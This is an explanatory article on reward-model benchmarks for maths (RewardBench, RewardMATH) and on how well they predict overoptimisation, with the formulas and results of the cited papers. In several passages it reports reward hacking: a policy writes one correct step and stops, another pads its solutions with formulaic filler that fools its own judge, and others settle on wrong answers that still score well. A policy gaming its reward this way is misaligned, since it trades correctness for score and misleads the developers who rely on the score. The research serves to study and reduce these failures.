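# Reward-model benchmarks for mathematical reasoning and how well they predict overoptimisation

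## What does a reward model do in mathematics, and what is overoptimisation?

A reward model takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score, which is used in place of a human's judgement or a check against an answer key. Developers use these scores either to choose the highest-scoring of several solutions written by a language model or to train the language model to write higher-scoring solutions. In both cases, researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

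The score only approximates correctness, and its errors matter more the harder a developer optimises for it. Overoptimisation occurs when, past some point, further optimisation raises the score but leaves the share of correct answers unchanged or lowers it. To predict which reward models are prone to this, developers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with correct and incorrect solutions. A good reward model should score the correct solutions higher.

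### One problem through the pipeline

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, together with some attempts by the paper's models. In one problem, a kennel keeps three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each, and the task is to work out how much food they need in a week. The shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, which makes 21 a day and 147 a week. One model multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and answered 49. A much larger model used the right amount of food per dog but counted only one dog of each breed, and answered 56.

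Cobbe and colleagues addressed this by training a second model to score solutions. They first trained a policy briefly on the problems, then drew 100 solutions from it for every training problem and trained the scoring model on labels showing whether each solution's final answer matched the key. On a new problem, they again drew 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which for the kennel problem was a solution ending in 147. With this selection step, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. The paper calls the scoring model a verifier, but it would now be called a reward model because it produces a learned score without access to the answer key for a new problem.

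This selection procedure is called best-of-n sampling. It does not change the policy's parameters, but the selected solutions follow a different distribution from the policy's original one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Drawing 100 solutions gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats and drawing 1,000 gives about 5.9, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many solutions.

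Training changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) the policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that higher-scoring solutions become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where x is a problem, y a solution that the policy π writes for it, r the reward model's score and E the average over problems and solutions. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, usually the policy as it was before this training, and β sets its weight. PPO also needs a second network, the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can reinforce a solution for beating the expectation and not simply for having a positive score.

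The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and the company DeepSeek got rid of it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO draws a group of solutions to the same problem and uses the group itself as the yardstick. Each solution's advantage is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's scores ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the policy writes three solutions to the kennel problem, ending in 147, 49 and 56, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, −1.0 and −0.3. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm then maximises

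min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the solution. The clipping removes any gain from moving that ratio further than ε in the favoured direction, which keeps single updates small. Now swap the first and last scores. The same arithmetic pushes the policy towards 56 just as firmly as it pushed towards 147, because correctness enters the procedure only through the reward model.

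In DeepSeek's run, with 64 solutions per question and β at 0.04, a policy of 7 billion parameters improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder collection. *DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard way to mitigate overoptimisation in PPO, but there is little evidence that the penalty does more than slow overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty and found that it acted like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

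Developers who have an answer key can skip the reward model and directly reward final answers that match it, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does. But there is no key for a new problem that a user types in, and many other fields don't have one even for the training problems.

### Three kinds of reward model

Nine of the 14 reward models that Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested are classifiers. The builders of a classifier take a pretrained language model, replace the final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one chosen and one rejected. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

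loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen solution, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in their scores into a probability that the chosen one is preferred. If the chosen solution leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means little on its own. The loss also doesn't depend on why the chosen solution scores higher. If chosen solutions in the training data tend to be tidier or longer, a model can lower its loss by scoring tidier or longer solutions higher.

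Cobbe and colleagues trained a similar model, called an outcome reward model, which learns from a right-or-wrong label on each whole solution instead of from pairs. Its weakness is that a solution can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out and still be labelled "correct".

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. For a solution with N steps, the loss that Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, give is the cross-entropy summed over the steps:

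loss = −Σᵢ [ ŷᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − ŷᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ) ]

with ŷᵢ equal to 1 if step i is correct and 0 if not, and yᵢ the model's predicted probability that it is correct. An outcome reward model usually has the same loss with a single term. In the kennel solution that ends in 49, a PRM should already give a low score to the line that feeds one shepherd instead of three. The labels are the expensive part. One public data set, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step-level human labels. The cheaper route is to let a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it arrives at the right answer, though Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that PRMs built on such estimates are worse at spotting wrong steps than language models acting as judges.

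The step scores must then be combined into one number. Multiplying them penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.9, a two-step solution gets 0.81 and an equally sound ten-step solution gets 0.35. Kim and colleagues use the geometric mean, which gives both solutions 0.9.

The remaining kind of reward model is a language model that acts as a judge. A developer can prompt an ordinary model to compare two solutions or rate one, with no additional training, or can train a specialised judge on example judgments and preference pairs. The developer can take the verdict from the judge's written text or from a probability. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, showed the judge a problem and a solution, asked "Is the answer correct?", and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward.

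### Proxy, gold and oracle reward

The proxy reward is the score being optimised, whatever kind of reward model produces it. To detect overoptimisation, researchers need a second measure that plays no part in selection or training. Human judgments would work, but such a study needs a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The large model's score is called the gold reward. The study treats it as the truth by definition, though it may not reflect what people want.

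In mathematics, the oracle reward, which is whether the final answer is correct, is a better measure than a gold reward model. Kim and colleagues use both. They took existing public reward models as proxies, and their gold model was the one that gave the highest accuracy when it picked the best of 64 solutions. They also checked the selected answers against the answer key.

### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

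As optimisation proceeds, the proxy reward and the true reward at first rise together. Then the proxy keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. Best-of-n sampling is enough to produce this pattern. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they drew up to 400 solutions per problem and declined beyond that. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of drawing a wrong solution that the scoring model rates highly.

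Rentschler and Roberts saw much more severe overoptimisation during training. Their policy, which also served as its own judge, improved from about 30% to over 90% correct on GSM8K without an answer key. When they continued training far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with filler such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different judges did not prevent the collapse, but including the correct answer in 1% of the judge's prompts largely did.

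Overoptimisation is usually described by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, but the law covers at least two mechanisms. One is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed. Picking high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances, so if the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise can never make the true reward fall as the proxy rises. They did observe a fall, so there must be another mechanism too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to strong optimisation moving the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

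Definitions of overoptimisation differ on whether the true reward must fall or only stop rising. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) first write that performance past a certain KL divergence "can plateau or degrade", but later give a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall. The wider sense is more useful here, because a rising score is misleading even when accuracy only stays flat. The paper's theory also gives a reason to expect a plateau. In its model, moving further from the starting policy stops helping once the KL divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, because those comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

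Reward hacking is worth distinguishing from overoptimisation, though Wang and colleagues treat the two as near-synonyms. In reward hacking, the policy comes to rely on features of its solutions that raise the score without making the mathematics more correct. Overoptimisation is the effect visible in a plot of the two rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy in training against a PRM hacked the reward by learning to write a single correct step and stop, leaving the problem unsolved. A cruder case appears in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. After PPO without a KL penalty, a solution that reached 23 when the target was 24 still scored 4.2, against 6.0 for a correct solution to another puzzle, and the policy eventually settled on wrong answers with moderate to high scores. But hacking need not reduce accuracy at once,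 since a policy can pad its solutions for extra reward while still getting better at algebra, and best-of-n can overoptimise on noise alone, without any policy learning.

### Why mathematics

When a reward model for chat does well on a benchmark but the resulting chatbot disappoints, the cause is hard to identify. The benchmark may be poor, or people may disagree about which replies are better, in which case no reward model could satisfy them all. Kim and colleagues chose mathematics to rule out such disagreement. Nobody disputes that the kennel needs 147 kilograms, so a reward model that prefers 56 is wrong, and a benchmark that gave it high marks is at fault too.

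The answer key is not perfect. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, and a solution can reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. These flaws are minor compared with the disagreements over what makes a good chat reply, though bad reasoning would matter a good deal to someone who wanted proofs rather than numbers.

A benchmark score might predict overoptimisation, meaning how far the proxy and the true reward diverge as optimisation proceeds, or it might predict the policy's final accuracy. Kim and colleagues summarise overoptimisation in a single number, γ. Evidence that a benchmark predicts one is not evidence that it predicts the other. For example, one reward model might raise a policy from 30% to 50% correct and then let it slip to 45% as training continues, while another raises the same policy to 38%, where accuracy and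 the reward model's score both level off. The first reward model overoptimises more but still produces the more accurate policy. Final accuracy also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, which a benchmark of fixed solutions does not measure.

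## Why did high scores on the first benchmark mislead?

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced the first general benchmark for reward models. Until then, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out data from earlier preference collections, where human annotators disagree so often that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety, code and mathematics. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response, and many of these pairs differ in a way that can be checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score. The benchmark reports the percentage of pairs the model gets right, called pairwise accuracy, so random scoring earns 50%.

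The mathematics subset contains 447 pairs, with problems from MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. The chosen solution in each pair is the human-written reference solution. The rejected solution comes from PRM800K, a collection of step-level human labels, and was generated by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 that had no training on human preferences (an "unaligned" model). Lambert and colleagues kept only the problems on which this model had made an error.

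Reward models soon scored highly on the benchmark. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the paper's ranking of open models, scored 97.3% on the reasoning section. Code and mathematics count equally in that section, so the model must have scored at least 94.6% on mathematics, even if its code score was perfect. In December 2024, *AceMath*, which introduced mathematical language models and reward models, described accuracy on the mathematics pairs as saturated at over 95%. A developer could reasonably have concluded that reward models had nearly mastered competition mathematics at this level.

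### How style gives the answer away

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote every correct solution and a language model wrote every incorrect one. People often skip steps that a language model would write out. For the kennel problem, a person might write only "(3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147", whereas a language model would typically give separate lines to the shepherds, the bulldogs, the daily total and the weekly total. *AceMath* describes the human solutions as typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this difference may partly explain the saturated scores. A reward model with a mild preference for brevity could score very well without checking any arithmetic.

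This preference would be useless in practice. In best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, all the candidates come from the same policy and look similar, so the reward model can't choose between them by telling human writing from machine writing. The preference might also do harm, since a policy in training could raise its reward by leaving out steps it needs.

Earlier research had found that reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores, so Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark with chosen responses that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This prevents a reward model from scoring well by favouring length, but in mathematics the chosen responses were so consistently shorter that a reward model could score well by favouring brevity.

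The spread of scores fits this explanation. The weakest reward models scored about 35% on the whole reasoning section, well below chance. A model that guessed on the code half would have to get only about 20% of the mathematics pairs right to average 35%. A strong preference for longer solutions would produce a score that far below 50%, whereas guessing would not. This explanation is only plausible, because the code pairs could also have pulled the average down.

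Lambert and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that response formats in areas such as reasoning may contain spurious correlations. They also describe the link between benchmark scores and the results of training as unresolved, and call studying it a crucial next step. Developers who used the scores to choose a reward model for training were assuming a link that nobody had yet shown.

### One wrong solution per problem

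Even if the pairs had matched in style, each problem would still have tested the reward model against a single error. A solution to the kennel problem can leave out one dog, leave out all the bulldogs, multiply by five days instead of seven or add incorrectly, and a reward model that catches one of these errors may miss the others. All the rejected solutions in RewardBench also come from one model, so they probably share that model's tendencies.

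Best-of-n sampling is a much harder test, because the reward model fails if it scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones. Suppose a policy generates 64 solutions, only one of them correct, and the reward model has a 99% chance of scoring the correct solution above any given wrong one. If those chances are independent, the correct solution gets the top score only 53% of the time (0.99⁶³).

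A smaller problem is that the subset has only 447 pairs. A score of 95% therefore has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the top models, whose scores are close together. Mathematics also makes up only one-ninth of the overall RewardBench score, which is the score most people saw, so a reward model can rank high overall and be poor at mathematics, or rank low and be good at it.

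### Are a fifth of the labels wrong?

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) argued that RewardBench's mathematics subset fails to measure robustness, and proposed a replacement called RewardMATH. The paper's project page adds that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, but it attributes the figure to unnamed "recent findings" and doesn't specify what counts as incorrect.

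Even if the figure is right, it doesn't follow that a fifth of RewardBench's pairs are wrong, because PRM800K's labels apply to individual steps and one solution can contain many. The chosen solutions come from MATH's references, so bad labels in PRM800K could affect only the selection of rejected solutions. If Lambert and colleagues counted a solution as erroneous because its final answer was wrong, the step labels hardly matter. But if they relied on a labeller having marked a step as wrong, some rejected solutions may be correct.

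The scores limit how serious this fault could be. Suppose both solutions were correct in 20% of the pairs. A reward model that judged only correctness, and did so perfectly, would pick the preferred solution in about half of those pairs and score around 90% overall. ArmoRM scored at least 94.6%, so either far fewer than 20% of the pairs have this fault, or reward models were using style to pick the preferred solution in the faulty pairs. I would not expect the labels to be the main problem in the first case, and in the second they matter mainly because they expose the style problem again.

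### How RewardMATH works

RewardMATH uses the same 500 problems but changes both the correct and the incorrect solutions. GPT-4 rewrites the human solution, so that the chosen solution also reads as machine-written and spells out its steps. Each problem gets nine wrong solutions instead of one. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which later used the benchmark, reports that these come from 14 popular models, some with public weights and some without. Such a collection is feasible in mathematics because correctness determines which solution is better, so annotators don't have to choose between wrong ones.

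The finished benchmark has 483 problems, 17 fewer than MATH500. Each problem has ten solutions, giving 4,830 solutions and 4,347 comparisons between a chosen and a rejected solution, nearly ten times as many comparisons as in RewardBench's mathematics subset.

The rewriting leaves some differences in style. All the chosen solutions now have GPT-4's phrasing, while the rejected ones come from a mixture of models, so a reward model that favours GPT-4's phrasing could still have an advantage. This cue is much weaker than the missing steps, but it complicates any result in which GPT-4 is the judge.

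The main measure is one-to-many accuracy, the share of problems on which the chosen solution outscores all nine rejected ones. Kim and colleagues concede that this is fairly strict, since a near miss counts the same as a complete failure, and they therefore also report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). To compute it, they rank the ten solutions by score, take 1 divided by the rank of the chosen solution, and average over the N problems:

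MRR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Suppose two of the nine rejected solutions outscore the chosen one. The chosen solution ranks third, so the problem adds 0 to one-to-many accuracy and 1/3 to the sum of reciprocal ranks. Pairwise accuracy on the same problem would be fairly high, at 7/9 or 78%, even though the reward model would have picked a wrong answer.

| Rejected solutions that outscore the chosen one | Pairwise accuracy | One-to-many accuracy | Reciprocal rank |
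|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 89% | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 78% | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 0% | 0 | 1/10 |

Random scoring ranks the chosen solution first on one problem in ten, so the chance level for one-to-many accuracy is 10%, compared with 50% for a pair. Random scoring gives an MRR of about 0.29.

### Why the scores fall

According to *AceMath*'s summary, most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Some of the drop from RewardBench's 95% occurs because a model must win all nine comparisons to get a RewardMATH problem right. A model that wins each comparison 95% of the time, independently of the others, wins all nine only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). To get 95% of the problems right, it would have to win about 99.4% of the individual comparisons.

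The nine comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same chosen solution. If that solution gets an unusually high score, it tends to beat all nine others. With random scoring, it beats them all 10% of the time, whereas nine independent coin tosses would all come up heads only 0.2% of the time. Without assuming independence, a reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy must get between 55% and 95% of the problems right. It gets 55% if it never loses more than one comparison per problem, and 95% if it loses all nine comparisons on each problem it gets wrong.

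Arithmetic alone can't explain a score of 30%. A reward model with that score loses at least one comparison on 70% of the problems, so its pairwise accuracy is at most 92%, and probably well below that. Any model that scores over 95% on RewardBench but 30% on RewardMATH is therefore also less accurate on individual comparisons. This would be expected if it had been relying on style, though some of the 14 models may also make more convincing mistakes than RewardBench's GPT-4 variant did.

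### Reversals in rank

The reward models also ranked in a different order on RewardMATH, which made RewardBench less useful for choosing between them. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, was among the top-ranked models on RewardBench. But it scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. The best model on RewardMATH was Internlm2-7b-reward.

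The OpenAssistant model's high rank was presumably on the mathematics pairs, because its overall RewardBench score in Lambert and colleagues' paper was only 69.5, nearly 20 points behind ArmoRM. With 1.4 billion parameters, it probably doesn't follow competition mathematics better than models several times larger. A stylistic shortcut is a more likely explanation for its high rank.

Kim and colleagues then used the reward models to select solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained for mathematics. Optimising against the OpenAssistant model led to rapid overoptimisation, whereas optimising against reward models with higher RewardMATH scores generally led to a smaller collapse. In the abstract, they claim a strong correlation between RewardMATH scores and the results of the optimised policy, and almost none for the existing benchmark. This is encouraging, but the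 people who built RewardMATH also chose the policies and reward models for the test.

RewardMATH also changed the style of the chosen solution and the number of rejected ones at the same time. Kim and colleagues combined solutions from the two benchmarks and concluded that both changes helped. Their 2025 paper extends this work by comparing sixteen designs.

All of these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are no guide to how a current reward model would do. The reversal still shows that a benchmark can put reward models in the wrong order even when the correct answer to every problem is undisputed.

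### Ties among prompted judges

Scores fell furthest for language models acting as judges. They had looked like plausible reward models on RewardBench, where GPT-4-0125-preview scored 86.9% on the reasoning section and Prometheus-7b-v2.0, a small model trained to evaluate responses, scored 76.5%. On RewardMATH, Kim and colleagues found that most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, below the 10% expected from random scoring.

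The below-chance scores came from ties, not from a systematic preference for wrong answers. RewardBench's judges compare two responses and name the better one. In direct assessment, a judge rates each solution on its own, and most of the models gave all ten solutions the same rating. The chosen solution must outscore every rejected one, so a tie for first place counts as a failure. A judge that gives 5 out of 5 to the correct solution and to one wrong solution, and 2 to the other eight, gets no credit even though it rated the correct solution above most of the wrong ones.

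Whether that is too harsh depends on how a developer plans to use the judge. In best-of-n sampling, a two-way tie at the top between a right and a wrong answer leaves a 50% chance of picking the right one, which is much better than picking at random from ten. When all the solutions tie, selection doesn't help. GRPO can't learn from the scores either, since every score equals the group's mean and every solution's advantage is therefore zero.

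Part of the failure comes from the coarse rating scale rather than the judge's grasp of mathematics. A developer who takes the reward from the probability of the word "Yes", as Rentschler and Roberts did, gets a continuous score and almost never sees a tie. The near-zero results therefore apply specifically to judges that rate solutions on a coarse scale. GPT-4, the exception, may have done better because it was the strongest at mathematics in the group, or partly because it had phrased all the chosen solutions. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

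### Later uses of RewardMATH

Other researchers have since used RewardMATH to test new kinds of reward. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave language-model judges external tools for checking responses. Its version of the benchmark pairs each of the 483 rewritten solutions with only one of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random, so random guessing is again right 50% of the time. The judges with tools consistently beat those without, and by a wider margin than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

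One explanation is that tools help more when a judge can't rely on style. Another is that RewardBench's pairs were so easy for ordinary judges that there was little left to improve. This is closer to the paper's own explanation, which is that RewardMATH is harder. The result for the judges with tools also comes from a single run, whereas the baselines are averages over five.

*Confidence as a Reward* uses a language model's own confidence as the reward instead of a separately trained scorer. It finds that this reward works well and that its quality correlates strongly with the model's reasoning ability. This is plausible because a model that can solve a problem can usually identify the right answer. The correlation also suggests that a high RewardMATH score may partly reflect skill at solving MATH problems, in which case it might not carry over to problems that are too hard for the reward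 model.

### How training data affects overoptimisation

Public reward models differ in size, training data and method all at once, so comparing them can't show why some resist overoptimisation better than others. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran a synthetic experiment. They trained proxy reward models on different amounts of data, optimised against each with both best-of-n sampling and PPO, and tracked the gold and oracle rewards as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew.

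The reward models trained on less data peaked at a lower KL divergence. This agrees with the theory of Aouad and colleagues, in which the useful distance from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this held exactly, ten times as much data would increase that distance by about 2.3 nats.

Overoptimisation appeared in both the gold reward and the oracle reward, so it can't be just an artefact of the gold model.

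## How is overoptimisation measured?

Researchers measure overoptimisation by optimising a policy against a reward model in increasing amounts and recording the true, or "gold", reward at each stage. Gao and colleagues developed the standard method. They plot the gold reward against the distance the policy has moved, fit a simple curve to the points and compare reward models by the curve's coefficients.

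Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models on 90% of the pairs and used the rest to check them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO. The prompts were general instructions, not mathematics problems.

Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted every model's scores to give the starting policy an average of 0. They also set the variance of the gold scores to 1 and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preferences as closely as possible. Without a step like this, a proxy curve lying above a gold curve means little.

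Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with public models and found the same main pattern. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

### Distance in best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the distance depends only on n. Imagine ranking everything the policy might write for a problem by its proxy score, and let u be the fraction of that output that a given solution outscores. For one random solution, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n solutions, u has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two densities:

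KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.17 nats for 64 solutions and 5.93 nats for 1,024. The calculation doesn't depend on the reward model, so at a given n every reward model produces a policy the same distance from the starting policy, and the true rewards of these policies can be compared directly.

The derivation requires that no two solutions tie. If the policy sometimes generates the same solution twice, the actual divergence is smaller than the formula gives. If it always generates the same solution, the divergence is zero, however many samples a developer draws. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the divergence, and it is least accurate on easy problems with short solutions that the policy often repeats.

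In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) cite earlier arguments that best-of-n makes an almost optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. That would make it an efficient way to apply optimisation pressure to a reward model. But they add that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence as their measure of distance, because the divergence itself behaves like a squared distance. Calling this square root x, they found that the gold reward in best-of-n sampling follows

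R(x) = x(α − βx)

and in reinforcement learning follows

R(x) = x(α − β log x)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate at which the true reward rises, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The curve peaks at x = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both values.

Suppose that the true reward is accuracy on mathematics problems, with α = 0.20 and β = 0.05. Accuracy then peaks at x = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of 20 percentage points over the starting policy. Reaching that peak takes about 147 solutions per problem. At 1,024 solutions the gain has fallen only to 19 points. It returns to zero at x = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million solutions per problem. Researchers who stop at 1,024 solutions can therefore see where the decline begins, but often not how large it becomes.

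Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to 1,000 solutions. They then drew up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. It can't hold indefinitely in mathematics, because the curve eventually falls without limit and accuracy can't go below zero.

The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more gradually, since log x grows more slowly than x. Its slope is infinite at x = 0, and Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably doesn't hold near that point. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

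Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more before it overoptimised. Coste and colleagues took best-of-n to 8.4 nats, while some of their PPO runs exceeded 150. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes still add to the divergence, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

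### The effects of size and data

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In the best-of-n curve, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as the models grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size and vary only β. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

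More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend across a wider range.

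They also asked whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data. Loss on held-out comparisons is a kind of benchmark score, so this is close to asking whether a benchmark can predict overoptimisation. They found only weak evidence that equal loss means equal robustness, even though the held-out comparisons came from the same policy and the same gold model as the training data, whereas those in a public benchmark come from neither.

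### From a curve to γ

Curves are awkward to compare with benchmark scores, because each reward model has a whole curve but only one score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues therefore reduced the curves to one number, the degree of overoptimisation:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

The curve f is fitted to the gold reward model and the curve g to the proxy, and both take the best-of-n form. γ is the area between the curves divided by the area under f, and k is the greatest distance in the experiment. A γ of 0 means that the curves coincide.

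The most natural reading is that f is the true reward of the selected solutions and g is their proxy reward. The true curve from the earlier example, x(0.20 − 0.05x), can be paired with a proxy curve that starts with the same slope but bends much less, x(0.20 − 0.01x). With 1,024 solutions, k is √5.93, or about 2.435. From 0 to k, the area between the curves is (0.04/3)k³, about 0.193, and the area under the true curve is 0.10k² − (0.05/3)k³, about 0.352. Dividing the first area by the second gives a γ of about 0.55.

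Kim and colleagues give the largest KL divergence as the upper limit of integration, although x is the square root of the KL divergence. If they had integrated to 5.93 in the example, the true curve would be below zero for a third of the range and γ would be close to 70. Their largest published γ is 1.02, so they presumably used the square root.

### Measurements on 14 reward models

Kim and colleagues measured γ for all 14 of their reward models with two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct. Each policy generated up to 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Gold γ uses the gold model's score for the selected solution as the true reward, and oracle γ uses whether the answer is correct.

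This takes a lot of computation, because a single reward model has to score over 500,000 solutions, about a hundred times as many as RewardMATH contains. Larger samples soon become impractical. When Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A benchmark that tracked γ would save most of this work.

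These are some of the results with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, next to the accuracy that each reward model achieved by selecting from 64 solutions:

| Reward model | Type | Oracle γ | Best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 0.416 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 0.457 | 52.8% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | Classifier | 0.598 | 46.0% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | Classifier | 0.661 | 41.6% |
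| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 0.782 | 37.8% |
| Llemma-7b PRM | PRM | 0.888 | 32.2% |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | Classifier | 0.970 | 29.6% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | Classifier | 0.994 | 26.2% |

The OpenAssistant model, which ranked well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, has the worst γ. ArmoRM, RewardBench's overall leader among open models, also ranks in the lower half. The two best models are PRMs, but the Llemma PRM does worse than most of the classifiers, so scoring each step doesn't guarantee a low γ. Size doesn't either, since the 20-billion-parameter Internlm2 model has a higher γ than the 7-billion-parameter version. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because they varied size while holding the training data fixed.

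Skywork-o1-Open-PRM was also the gold model, so its gold γ is 0 by construction, but its oracle γ of 0.416 is far from perfect. Another reward model could have a low gold γ partly because it makes the same mistakes as the gold model. Oracle γ is therefore better evidence wherever an answer key exists.

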